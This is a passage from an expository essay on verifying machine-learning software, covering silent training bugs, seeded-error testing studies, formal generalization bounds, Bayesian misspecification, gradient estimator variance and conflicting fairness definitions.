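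The 33.8% figure applies only to five general-purpose tools, run with default settings on this benchmark's bugs, which people had found in some other way. The benchmark leaves out bugs that an earlier tool caught before release, since no user would have reported them, and silent bugs that nobody has noticed.

### Seeding errors on purpose

Nobody knows how many real bugs remain undiscovered, so researchers can plant known errors in working programs and count how many a test detects. Gwardys (2026) did this in *torchtest2*, using 17 kinds of silent bug and 103 neural networks. The paper's tool, also called torchtest2, runs up to 18 quick checks on a single batch of examples. It checks, for instance, that every parameter receives a gradient, and that the answer for one image doesn't change when another image in the batch does.

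Gwardys compared torchtest2 with an older set of checks, with a monitor that watches training for warning signs, and with a popular piece of advice called overfitting one batch. To follow this advice, a programmer trains the model repeatedly on a few examples and checks that the loss drops. These are the detection rates for some of the planted errors:

| Planted error | torchtest2 | Older checks | Training monitor | Overfitting one batch |
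|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learning rate is zero | 96% | 82% | 77% | 89% |
| Earlier layers receive no gradient | 96% | 82% | 76% | 0% |
| The model ignores which tokens are padding | 93% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A layer that should stay fixed changes | 89% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Examples in a batch influence each other | 65% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Overfitting one batch detects an error only if the error stops the model from learning. To see whether the results would hold for other models, Gwardys stopped changing torchtest2 and ran it on 191 networks from families it had not been tried on. It detected 78% of 2,561 planted errors, compared with 48% for the monitor, 40% for the older checks and 22% for overfitting one batch. A test that only confirmed that one training step runs detected none.

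Gwardys also wrote 20 small programs with typical mistakes. In one, a hand-written gradient function leaves out a factor, the same kind of mistake as in the softplus example. Of the methods compared, only torchtest2 flagged it. One of torchtest2's optional checks compares gradients with numerical estimates, much as Simard and colleagues recommended.

However, Gwardys designed both the tool and the planted errors, and real errors are often of other kinds. A collection of 28 PyTorch problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow included nine silent bugs, of which torchtest2 could detect only three. It could also detect only three of 18 errors from TrainCheck's collection. Most of the others were in the training loop, the data pipeline, the framework or the coordination between GPUs, and a tool that examines the model before training can't detect errors there.

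Seeded errors can also be used to test the premise that different causes produce the same symptoms. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, planted faults in 38 programs and trained a classifier to identify the type of fault from measurements such as the loss and accuracy in the first five passes through the data. Guessing among the four types would score 0.25. The classifier scored 0.469 when its training data included other runs of the same programs, but only 0.279, hardly better than guessing, on programs absent from that data.

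A developer may therefore learn little from the curves of an unfamiliar program. Jahan used a simple classifier and small, older kinds of network, so a better method might get more information from the same curves. The planted faults were mostly unsuitable layers, settings and loss functions, and none was label noise, so the experiment doesn't show how well anyone can tell a bug from bad data.

Neither study measured how much a typical silent error reduces accuracy. *Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026), a data set by the same researcher, contains records of 9,845 runs with planted faults and 4,382 correct runs from 59 programs, with evaluation metrics for every pass through the data. Someone could use these records to calculate how much each kind of fault reduces accuracy on average. The results would apply to small programs from Stack Overflow, and the mix of planted faults may not match the mistakes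 people really make.

### Data, settings or code

Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, present evidence that the worst errors in learning software are often outside the gradients, which makes a theorem about gradients less useful. They trained a small language model on 168,574 medical questions and answers, once with PyTorch and once with numbat, a framework that shares no code with PyTorch, and looked for the reason wherever the results differed.

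They found 17 faults in this way, five of which stopped the program. The most harmful was a mismatch in how the software formatted the text of each example before passing it to the model. It changed the loss on unseen data by 0.15, about 500 times as much as the arithmetic faults did. That change was about two fifths the size of the improvement over the full training run, in which the loss fell from 2.53 to 2.16 between the first and last of 42 evaluations. In the final comparison, the losses of the two frameworks differed by only 0.134% on average.

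This was one small model, and Tran and Dang reconstructed the list of faults from their development records. But the results from Amazon are similar. Of Plumbline's 32 silent problems, 11 were in the formatting of text or the choice of tokens to learn from. Another ten arose when software converted a model to another format or resumed an interrupted run. A theorem like Certigrad's doesn't describe the parts of the software where these 21 problems occurred.

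Several of these parts have simple specifications. For example, a program that resumes training should have exactly the state it saved. One framework broke this rule with GLM-5.3-Flash by losing the optimizer's step count. The loss then differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. Proving properties like this one might prevent more harm than proving more theorems about derivatives.

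Jiang and colleagues counted causes in a different way. They collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, mostly from public bug reports:

| Location of the cause | Share of 88 errors |
|---|---|
| The user's own code | 32% |
| The training framework | 32% |
| Mathematical operations | 12% |
| Hardware and its drivers | 12% |
| The compiler | 8% |
| Other | 4% |

Some errors in the user's code are poor design choices that the programmer implemented correctly, such as an unsuitable loss function. A proof that the code matches its design would not catch those. Programs can also fail because of the environment they run in. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 400 failed jobs on a Microsoft platform, in which 35% of the failures came from differences between the developer's computer and the platform.

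None of these studies measures how often a disappointing result comes from noisy data or a badly chosen model instead of a software error. Jiang and colleagues started with known errors, so their sample excludes every case in which the data were the cause. Without that number, we can't tell whether it is reasonable for developers to suspect their data first.

### A reference is a kind of specification

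Supporters of proof can point out that silent errors are common, that some last for years, and that ordinary evaluations at leading companies failed to reveal them. Supporters of testing can reply that tests and comparisons found most of the errors in these studies. Both are right, but the reply is weaker than it seems because the studies' counts leave out errors that no method can find.

The successful tests, like proofs, also needed something to check the software against. Plumbline compares a framework with the official release of a model, Tran and Dang compared two frameworks, and TrainCheck relies on examples of correct training. A reference implementation is a kind of specification, because it determines the right output for every input it is run on. Anyone who has one already has part of what a proof requires. The next step is to prove that the fast program agrees with the reference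 on all inputs, as Selsam and colleagues did with the slow version of Certigrad, and as tools such as TrainVerify do for plans that divide training among many GPUs.

Comparing a program's results with a reference reveals an error only if the reference doesn't share it. Comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 96% of the silent bugs that TransFuzz found in PyTorch. Both processors run the same library, so a mistake in its logic affects both in the same way. Tran and Dang controlled numbat from six programming languages, but they point out that this is still only one test of its arithmetic. They also cite an older experiment in which people who separately wrote versions of the same program made some of the same mistakes.

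Sometimes there is no reference implementation to compare against. In Amazon's test, Plumbline had no separate implementation of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to use, so the step check produced no result for the model's layers. A proof would not have been an easy alternative, because someone would first have had to write down what those layers should compute.

### An experiment that could settle the question

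None of these studies used proofs and tests on the same errors. For a direct comparison, an independent group could plant errors in a working training program. The errors should resemble recorded real ones, with realistic proportions in text formatting, saved states, compilers and gradients. One team would write specifications and try to prove that the program meets them, while another would build references and tests. Both teams would have the same time and AI tools, and neither would know the number of errors.

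Some of the material already exists. Li and colleagues have 77 real compiler bugs, each with a version of PyTorch from before and after the repair, and Gwardys has published the code that plants errors in models. The organisers would also have to train a model with each error that a team missed, to measure how much the error changes the results. If the proof team found errors with large effects that the testers missed, that would be strong evidence for verifying learning code. If the testers missed only errors that barely changed the results, the sceptics would be right that proof isn't worth the effort. Both teams might also miss the same errors because they misunderstood what the program should do, in which case better specifications would matter more than the choice between proofs and tests.

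The claim that learning software is an especially good target for verification also needs a comparison with conventional software. The organisers could repeat the experiment on a program of similar size, such as a compression library or a database. Proof may find more errors than testing in both kinds of program, so noisy data and graceful degradation would be a special reason to verify learning software only if proof's advantage were larger for that kind.

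## What proofs guarantee when data are noisy or the model is wrong

Suppose the proof team in that experiment proves that all the learning code meets its specification. The training data may still contain wrong labels, and the model may describe the data poorly. The proof's value then depends on what its theorem assumes about the data. For example, label noise can make a theorem about the perceptron inapplicable, while many bounds on accuracy remain true.

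### A perceptron that never stops

Murphy and colleagues proved that their perceptron program eventually stops if some choice of weights separates the two classes. They also proved that whenever it stops, its weights classify every training example correctly.

The guarantee of correct weights is immediate, because the program stops only after a full pass without a mistake. To prove that the program stops, they bound the number of mistakes it can make. Write each example as a vector x, with an extra entry of 1 for the constant term, and a label l that is +1 or −1. After a mistake, the program adds l·x to its weights w, which for simplicity start at zero. Let w* be weights that separate the classes, and let a be the smallest value of l(w*·x) over the examples, which is positive. Two limits then apply after k mistakes:

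- Each mistake increases w*·w by at least a, so w*·w is at least ak. Since w*·w can't exceed ‖w*‖‖w‖, it follows that ‖w‖² ≥ a²k²/‖w*‖².
- A mistake happens only when l(w·x) ≤ 0, so adding l·x increases ‖w‖² by at most ‖x‖². If M is the largest ‖x‖² in the data, then ‖w‖² ≤ Mk.

The lower limit grows with k² and the upper limit only with k, so both can hold only while

k ≤ M‖w*‖²/a².

For instance, suppose there are two examples with one measurement each, 2 with the label +1 and 0 with the label −1. The function x − 1 separates them, which gives a = 1, ‖w*‖² = 2 and M = 5, so the program can make at most 10 mistakes. If it processes the 2 first, it makes three mistakes and stops with the function 2x − 1.

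Suppose someone adds another example with the measurement 2 and labels it −1 by mistake. No weights can put the same input in both classes, so the data are inseparable. The theorem no longer guarantees that the program stops, and in fact it can't. If the data contain only the two conflicting examples, the program adds the vector (1, 2) to its weights, subtracts it again, and repeats this forever. With a limit on the number of passes, it ends without returning any weights.

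A wrong label can also leave the data separable. Suppose the measurements are 0, 1 and 2, and the correct labels are −1, +1 and +1, but someone records the label for measurement 1 as −1. The program stops, and the theorem guarantees that the final weights agree with every recorded label, so they misclassify measurement 1.

Users can't tell an endless run from a slow one by waiting. The sonar data, for example, were separable but took 275,227 passes. The bound on mistakes doesn't provide a time limit, because calculating it requires a separator w*, which is what the user is looking for. Murphy and colleagues suggest adding a verified procedure that decides whether the data are separable. The combined program would always finish, with either a separator or a proof that none exists.

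### From training accuracy to new data

The perceptron theorem covers only the training examples. A generalization bound limits, with a stated probability, how far accuracy on a sample can differ from accuracy on the distribution the sample came from. *Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) proves such bounds in Coq for networks trained with TensorFlow, using a system called MLCERT.

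The derivation starts with a single classifier that someone chose before seeing the data. Each of the m examples is an independent trial that the classifier gets right or wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the classifier's accuracy on the sample exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most exp(−2ε²m).

Training chooses a classifier after seeing the data, so it may choose one that happened to do unusually well on them. The solution is to bound the probability that any classifier in the whole class H did that well by luck. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which gives

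|H| · exp(−2ε²m),

where |H| is the number of classifiers in the class. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

Bagnall and Stewart trained a small network with 10 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. To keep |H| small, they stored each weight in two bits. The weights between the pixels and the hidden neurons take 15,680 bits, those between the hidden neurons and the ten outputs take 200, and four scaling constants take 64. That makes 15,944 bits, so there are 2^15,944 possible networks. With 240,000 training examples and a failure probability of 10⁻⁹,

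ε = √((11,052 + 21) / 480,000) ≈ 0.152.

The network classified 92.5% of the training examples correctly, so the theorem certifies an accuracy of only 77% on new data.

A holdout set, which plays no part in training, gives a much better result. The network is already fixed when it meets these examples, so the factor |H| disappears. With 40,000 holdout examples, ε is √(21/80,000), or about 0.016. Bagnall and Stewart also tried a version of the network with 16-bit weights:

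| Weights | Training accuracy | Certified from training data | Holdout accuracy | Certified from holdout data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 92.5% | 77% | 92.6% | 91% |
| 16 bits | 95.8% | 53% | 95.7% | 94% |

The 16-bit network is more accurate, but its training data give a weaker guarantee because there are far more possible 16-bit networks. The 2-bit network would need about 21.6 million examples to reach ε = 0.016 from training data alone. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters would need more than 5.5 billion independent examples to bring ε below 1, and an ε above 1 guarantees nothing.

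More sophisticated bounds haven't removed the need for holdout data. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a probability distribution over networks and depend on how far training moves that distribution from one chosen in advance. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) reports that, for neural networks, the best PAC-Bayes bounds are still significantly weaker than estimates from a holdout set. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) proposes a certificate for deep networks that also relies on held-out error.

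MLCERT's theorem holds for any training procedure that turns a training set into one of the networks in H. A faulty gradient may lower a network's accuracy on the training data, but the bound still applies to the gap between that accuracy and the true one. Users who want only this guarantee don't need verified training code, but the program that counts correct answers does have to work. Bagnall and Stewart used a small unverified one.

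### Dependence, poisoning, drift and label noise

The bound assumes that the examples are independent. If the 40,000 holdout images were really 4,000 images with ten copies of each, ε should be 0.051, and a certificate based on 0.016 would be too strong.

The holdout set must also not influence the choice of network. A developer who prepares 1,000 networks and keeps the one with the best holdout score has to put |H| = 1,000 back into the formula, which raises ε only from 0.016 to 0.019. But a developer who keeps adjusting a network in response to its holdout score could have ended up with any of far more networks, and all of them count toward |H|.

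Bagnall and Stewart warn that their guarantees don't cover attackers who poison the training data or changes in the data distribution after deployment. How much harm these do depends on the kind of bound. If an attacker replaces 1% of the training examples, the measured accuracy of every network in H changes by at most one percentage point, so the 77% certificate becomes 76%. A certificate from a clean holdout set doesn't change, since it applies to a network trained on any data. But an attacker may want the network to misread only digits that carry a rare mark. Average accuracy would hardly change, so the bound would still be true but wouldn't reveal the attack.

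Drift can do more damage. Suppose a network has a true accuracy of 91%, but after deployment a fifth of the images come from people with an unfamiliar style of handwriting, and the network classifies half of those correctly. Its accuracy falls to about 83%. The theorem still holds for the original distribution, but users now depend on the network's accuracy on a different one.

Label noise doesn't invalidate the bound, because the distribution consists of inputs together with their recorded labels. If mistakes are as common in new data as in the sample, they are part of that distribution. But they limit the accuracy that anyone can certify. If 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, even the true rule agrees with only 90% of them. A network that memorised the training set would score 100% on it and at most 90% on new data. If ε is below 0.1, the theorem shows that any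 network in the class is very unlikely to have a gap that large.

Systematic labelling mistakes are worse than random ones. If whoever labelled the digits recorded every crossed 7 as a 1, a network that learned to do so too would score well on both the sample and new data labelled the same way. The bound would certify how well the network agrees with the recorded labels, including the wrong ones.

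### One wrong label in a blood test

Some generalization theorems assume that every label is correct. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2021) describes a scientist who wants to diagnose a disease from the level of a protein in the blood. Patients have the disease exactly when their level is at or below some unknown threshold t. The learning program looks at a sample of patients whose status is known and sets its threshold at the highest level among those who are ill.

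If every label is right, this estimate can't be above t, so the program makes mistakes only for people whose levels lie between the estimate and t. Suppose 5% of the population have levels in an interval that ends at t. If at least one patient in the sample has a level in that interval, the estimate is in it too, and the program is wrong for at most 5% of people. The probability that none of n patients has a level there is 0.95ⁿ, which is 4.8% for 59 patients. So with a sample of 59, there is a more than 95% chance that the program is wrong for at most 5% of people.

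Writing the proof in Lean required care with a step that two textbooks get wrong. They choose an interval that contains exactly the desired share of the population, but such an interval may not exist. If 10% of people have a level of exactly t, no interval ending at t contains exactly 5%. The argument still works with the shortest interval that contains at least 5%, because mistakes can then occur only strictly above its lower end, and at most 5% of people have levels there.

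The assumption about labels matters far more in practice. Suppose protein levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the true threshold is 20. If the records list one healthy patient with a level of 90 as ill, the program sets its threshold at 90 or higher and misdiagnoses at least 70% of the population. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, a sample of 59 patients has a 38% chance of including a healthy person recorded as ill.

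Collecting more data makes this worse. A sample of 1,000 patients would include about eight such people, and the highest of eight random levels between 20 and 100 is about 91 on average. The program would then be wrong for about 71% of the population, even though it meets its specification. A program that chose the threshold with the fewest mistakes on the sample would be much less sensitive to a few wrong labels. It could also be given a bound like MLCERT's, which doesn't require a rule to fit the labels perfectly.

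### Learning theory in Lean since MLCERT

MLCERT's formula requires a finite number of possible models. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound without this requirement. The bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the functions in a class can match a random sequence of plus and minus signs. A class that can match random signs well can also fit random mistakes in the labels, so its performance on a sample is weaker evidence of how it will perform on new data.

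In their theorem, f ranges over a class of functions whose values lie between −b and b. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap between any function's average on the sample and its true average is at most

2R + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n),

where R is the Rademacher complexity and n the number of examples. For linear functions w·x, with ‖w‖ at most W and ‖x‖ at most X, they prove that the complexity on any sample is at most XW/√n. If X and W are both 1 and there are 10,000 examples, this is 0.01 whether the function has ten weights or ten million. In MLCERT's formula, by contrast, every additional weight makes the bound worse.

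This linear result is about the function's outputs. Turning it into a bound on a loss usually takes another standard theorem, which Sonoda and colleagues list as future work. The general theorem allows label noise, because an example can include its recorded label and no function has to fit the labels perfectly. It requires independent examples, but Sonoda and colleagues put that requirement in the definition of a sample rather than in the theorem's list of assumptions, so a reader has to check the definitions as well.

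Other groups have extended this work in 2026:

- Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, formalised a large body of theory in Lean and applied it to least-squares regression. Some of the main results they rely on are about Gaussian random variables, so theorems that use them don't automatically cover other kinds of noise.
- *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) concerns bounds that become tighter when the best available rule makes few mistakes. Its authors formalised the main results without adding axioms, but one earlier lemma enters the proof as an explicit assumption.
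- Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, weakened a technical condition in a classical proof that certain infinite classes are learnable. The result is for labels that come from a rule in the class, so, like the blood-test theorem, it excludes label noise.

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) instead applies the interval methods of neural-network verifiers to the training process. A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the loss of the resulting model. The paper's software computes bounds on every set of parameters that training could reach after such a replacement, then uses them to bound the change in the loss.

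Stability on the observed data set doesn't guarantee stability on others. The method therefore also computes limits for replacing several examples at once, and gives less weight to data sets that differ from the observed one in more examples. If this weight falls by a factor of e for every √n replaced examples, extending the bound from one data set to all of them multiplies it by about 3.9 at 95% confidence. On problems ranging from toy data to the final classification layer of a large language model, the method gave bounds orders of magnitude tighter than those from other sound methods.

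The guarantee bounds the gap averaged over all possible training sets, so the gap for one particular model may exceed the bound. A looser bound for a single model is also sketched. Both bounds assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

### An exact answer from the wrong model

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a distribution describing what someone believes about a parameter before seeing data. It combines the prior with a statistical model of the data to produce a posterior, which describes what they should believe afterwards. Aiken planned to verify programs that compute or sample from posteriors. The specification of such a program takes the statistical model as given, so the program can meet its specification even if the model is wrong.

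Suppose a program has to estimate the mean μ of some measurements. Its model is that they come from a Gaussian distribution N(μ, 1), with a variance of 1, and its prior is flat, meaning that it favours no value of μ. For 100 measurements with average x̄, the posterior is exactly N(x̄, 1/100). The interval that contains μ with 95% probability according to this posterior is

x̄ ± 1.96/√100 = x̄ ± 0.196.

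Now suppose the measurements really have a variance of 9. The average of 100 of them has a standard deviation of 3/√100 = 0.3. The interval contains the true mean only if the average is within 0.196 of that mean, which is 0.196/0.3 = 0.65 standard deviations. For a Gaussian, this happens about 49% of the time.

| True variance | How often the "95%" interval contains the true mean |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.99% |
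| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 9 | 49% |
| 100 | 16% |

More data doesn't help. With 10,000 measurements, the interval and the spread of the average are both ten times narrower, so the interval still contains the true mean 49% of the time. A proof that the program computes the posterior exactly would be correct in every row of the table.

*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) gives this example with an arbitrary true variance and proves a general result. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates around the parameter that brings the model closest to the true distribution in KL divergence. For large n, the posterior variance is approximately V⁻¹/n, where V is the average curvature of the model's log probability at that parameter. But the variance of the estimate across data sets is about V⁻¹DV⁻¹/n, where D is the variance of the slope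 of the log probability. If the model is correct, D equals V and the two formulas agree. In the example, V is 1 and D is 9, so the interval has the right centre but is only a third as wide as it should be.

When a model is wrong, its intervals can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the true distribution. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for hierarchical models, in which some parameters themselves come from a distribution.

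One remedy is bagging, which fits the model to many data sets resampled from the original and averages the posteriors. *Variational bagging* (2025) uses it to make posteriors more robust. In the example, resampling adds a variance of about 9/100 to the posterior's 1/100, so the interval becomes x̄ ± 0.62 and contains the true mean about 96% of the time. If the data's variance had really been 1, however, bagging would have made the interval about 1.4 times as wide as necessary. Someone could verify a bagging program too, but would first have to decide that the exact posterior is the wrong thing to compute.

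### When more data make predictions worse

In that example the estimate was good and only the interval was wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a case in which the predictions are bad as well. They generate each data point by tossing a fair coin. If it lands heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is Gaussian noise with mean zero. If it lands tails, x and y are both zero. The best prediction of y is therefore always zero.

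The program chose among polynomials of different degrees, up to 50 in one experiment. It assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere, which was false because the points at (0, 0) had no noise. The simplest model predicted zero everywhere, which was the best prediction available, and the program gave that model a substantial prior probability. Even so, as the data grew, the posterior moved towards increasingly complex models that predicted poorly.

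The program predicted badly when the data included the points at (0, 0), even though they lie exactly on the correct line. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained it only on the other points, for which its assumption about noise is true, it predicted well. They concluded that the misspecified noise caused the bad predictions.

Their remedy, SafeBayes, raises the probability of the data to a power η between 0 and 1, which makes the posterior respond less strongly to the data. The method sets η by measuring how well the posterior predicts each new data point from the earlier ones. In the polynomial experiment it set η to about 0.4, and the predictions became good. In the example with the wrong variance, η = 1/9 would give the interval exactly the right width.

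Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to learn whether real data cause similar failures. But their experiment shows that inference can predict poorly even when the code is correct, the sample is large and the model class contains the best prediction.

### Does verified code locate the fault?

Supporters of proof can accept all of this and still argue that proofs save time. If developers know that the code is correct, a disappointing result must come from the data or the model, so they don't have to look for bugs.

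This works well for the perceptron. If a verified perceptron is still running after a week, either the data are inseparable or it needs more time, and a test for separability would settle which. With an unverified program, the developer would also have to consider a bug in the update rule. Similarly, in the Gaussian example, if intervals from a verified program keep missing the true mean, the program's arithmetic isn't the reason. But a developer could find the fault in the model without a proof by calculating the variance of the 100 measurements. It would almost always be between 0.6 and 1.5 if the model were right, and here it would be about 9.

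The claim is much weaker for a neural network. A proof that the gradients are correct doesn't rule out any of the rival explanations that Selsam and colleagues list, and some of these, such as numerical instability, are not faults in the data or the model. The proof also doesn't rule out faults in the rest of the software, where about two thirds of the silent problems at Amazon occurred.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that software errors cause half of all disappointing results, and that a third of those errors are in code the theorem covers. The proof then rules out the cause of one sixth of disappointing results. Errors in the rest of the software cause another third, which is 40% of the results that remain (1/3 divided by 5/6). A developer who concluded that the data or the model must be at fault would therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time. The figure of one half is a guess, because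 nobody has measured it. If software errors caused only a tenth of disappointing results, their share after the proof would be about 7%, but the proof would have ruled out the cause of only about 3% of disappointing results.

Even if a proof covered all the software, the developer would still need an experiment to tell whether errors came from noisy data or a wrong model. In the earlier regression example, label noise and a misspecified model both gave a mean squared error of 1. Repeated measurements at the same input would distinguish them, because the recorded answers would differ with label noise, whereas with the curved data they would be identical and the line would miss them.

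Such experiments can also provide evidence about the code. When Grünwald and van Ommen left out the points at (0, 0), the same program began to predict well, so a bug that affects every data set probably didn't cause the failure. A bug that appears only when many inputs are identical could still explain the results, and a proof would help by excluding it. The mathematics in such work can also contain mistakes. In 2018 Grünwald and van Ommen corrected a formula in the 2014 paper after a reader, Tom Viering, noticed an error. They mentioned no effect on the experiments in their note about the correction.

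One way to judge how useful the diagnosis is would be to record how often each cause is responsible for disappointing results in practice. For a year, a few companies could trace every such result to its cause and count how many came from bad data, a poor model or bugs.

The other is a trial in which researchers would give developers programs that fail for various reasons, including label noise, misspecified models, poor optimization settings, and bugs inside and outside the code that a proof covers. Some developers would know that the gradient code has a proof, some would have only the results of numerical gradient checks, and some would have neither. The researchers would measure how long each group took to find the cause and how often it blamed the wrong one. If the group with the proof did no better than the group with gradient checks, easier diagnosis would not be a reason to prefer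 proofs to tests. The trial should also record how often developers with a proof overlook bugs in code that the proof doesn't cover, since confidence in the gradients could lead them to stop checking the software too soon.

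## How the choice of property changes the guarantee

A model that refuses every loan application never changes its answer, so it is locally robust at every input. It also treats similar applicants alike, approves the same share of every group, and never refuses someone while approving an otherwise identical person with a lower income. A verifier could prove all four properties, but no bank would want the model. People therefore learn little from hearing that a machine-learning system is "verified" unless they know which property was proved.

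### The properties people have proposed

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) sorts the properties researchers wanted neural networks to have into ten kinds. The table draws on that list and adds some properties of learning code.

| Subject of the proof | Property | What a proof guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning code | Exact derivative | The program returns the true gradient of the loss | Whether the loss rewards the right behaviour |
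| Learning code | Unbiased gradient estimate | The estimates average to the true gradient | How far a single estimate can be from it |
| Learning code | Agreement with a reference | Two programs always give the same output | Whether the reference is right |
| Learning code | Learnability | Enough examples probably yield an accurate rule | Wrong labels and changes in the data |
| Trained model | Input-output relation | Every input in one set gives an output in another | Inputs outside the set, and series of outputs |
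| Trained model | Local robustness | The answer stays the same near one input | Whether the answer is right there |
| Trained model | Global robustness | Any two similar inputs give similar outputs | Whether the outputs are right |
| Trained model | Monotonicity | Raising a certain input never lowers the output | By how much the output should rise |
| Trained model | Individual fairness | Similar people get similar outputs | Who counts as similar |
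| Trained model | Demographic parity | Every group gets a given output equally often | How accurate the model is for each group |
| Trained model | Counterfactual fairness | A person would get the same output if a protected attribute were different | Whether the causal model behind the comparison is right |
| Larger system | Minimum distance | A moving vehicle never gets too close to an object | Whether the model of the vehicle and street is right |

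Seshia and colleagues also distinguish trace properties, which a single run can violate, from hyperproperties, which can be judged only by comparing runs. One altered photograph is enough to disprove local robustness at a given photograph. Disproving monotonicity takes two loan applicants, and disproving demographic parity takes statistics about a whole population. They say that specifications of learning algorithms tend to be trace properties, but unbiasedness isn't one. An unbiased estimator can produce a single gradient estimate that is far from the true gradient, so a tester has to average many estimates.

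### An unbiased gradient can be a poor one

Certigrad's theorem guarantees unbiased gradient estimates but doesn't limit how much they vary. The earlier example squared a random number z drawn from N(θ, 1). At θ = 1, the pathwise estimate 2z and the score-function estimate z²(z − θ) both average 2, but their variances are 4 and 30.

To see where the 30 comes from, write z as 1 + u, where u comes from a standard Gaussian. The score-function estimate becomes

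(1 + u)²u = u + 2u² + u³.

The averages of u², u⁴ and u⁶ are 1, 3 and 15, and the odd powers average zero. So the estimate averages 2 and its square averages 1 + 6 × 3 + 15 = 34. The variance is therefore 34 − 2² = 30.

The difference grows with the distance from the minimum. The pathwise variance is always 4, while the score-function variance is θ⁴ + 14θ² + 15. Suppose training starts at θ = 10, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the estimate. With either estimate, the first step leads to 8 on average, as it would with the exact gradient, but the standard deviation is 0.2 for the pathwise estimate and 10.7 for the score function. The squared distance from the best value, θ = 0, is 100 before the step. On average, the pathwise step lowers it to 64, while the score-function step raises it to 178.

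Adding parameters makes the problem much worse. With 100 parameters, all equal to 1, and a loss equal to the average of z₁² + … + z₁₀₀², each component of the score-function estimate has a variance of about 41,000, while the pathwise variance is still 4. To estimate one component with a standard error of a tenth of its true value, a program would have to average 100 pathwise estimates or about a million score-function estimates. A program that used score-function estimates could therefore be proved unbiased and still be useless in practice.

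Certigrad's transformations lead to less noisy estimates, but Selsam and colleagues didn't prove that the transformations reduce the variance. Someone could also prove a bound on the variance, although for a neural network it would have to hold for all the parameter values that training might reach.

Unbiasedness can also be too strict a requirement. Developers often clip large gradients to keep training stable, and the average of the clipped gradients is generally not the true gradient. A specification that required every update to be unbiased would rule out clipping.

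### Fairness properties that exclude each other

A bank that wants to prove its model is fair has to choose a definition of fairness first, and some reasonable definitions can't all hold at once. Suppose a program flags loan applicants it predicts will default, and the bank refuses everyone it flags. In one group 50% of applicants would default, and in another 20% would. In both groups, 80% of the people the program flags would default (a precision of 0.8), and it flags 80% of the people who would default (a true-positive rate of 0.8).

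| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Would repay, but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Reliable applicants in the first group are four times as likely to be refused. This isn't a bug, because the other numbers determine the false-positive rate. If a share p of a group would default, then

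false-positive rate = true-positive rate × (1 − precision)/precision × p/(1 − p).

Alexandra Chouldechova drew attention to this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a paper on tools that predict whether defendants will commit another crime. If p differs between two groups, an imperfect program can't have the same precision, true-positive rate and false-positive rate in both. The bank could lower the first group's false-positive rate to 5% by flagging only 25 of its reliable applicants, but precision would then be 94% in the first group and 80% in the second.

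Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They wanted a score to mean the same probability of default in every group, people who later default to have the same average score in every group, and people who later repay to have the same average score in every group. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have the same default rate or the predictions are perfect.

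Even a program that predicted perfectly would violate demographic parity, because it would approve 50% of the first group and 80% of the second. It would also fail the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses as a guide to possible discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, selecting a protected group at less than four fifths of the majority's rate can count as evidence of discrimination. Here the ratio is 50/80, or 0.625.

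A fairness proof may also stop applying even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the share of the second group who would default rises to 30%, while the program's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same. Its precision in that group rises from 80% to 87%, so a proof that precision is equal in both groups no longer applies to the applicants.

The name of a fairness theorem can mislead people too. Tristan and colleagues report a Lean proof of "demographic parity", but its subject is a null model, the description of a fair selection process that a statistical test compares with real data. In this model the majority's selection rate θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the minority's rate φ is equally likely to be anything from 0.8θ to 1. The theorem is

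0.8 × Pr[a majority candidate is selected] ≤ Pr[a minority candidate is selected].

To prove it, they write the random program as an ordinary function of random numbers drawn in advance. A candidate is selected when one of these numbers, u, falls below the selection rate. Any u that leads to selection at a rate of 0.8θ also leads to selection at the higher rate φ, so the inequality follows.

This property is the four-fifths rule, not demographic parity, which would require equal selection rates. Averaged over the whole model, the rates are 50% for the majority and 70% for the minority. The proof is still useful to an investigator because it shows that the "fair" hypothesis in the test meets the legal standard, though it doesn't show that any employer or classifier is fair. The proof would have failed if the programmer had typed 0.08 instead of 0.8.

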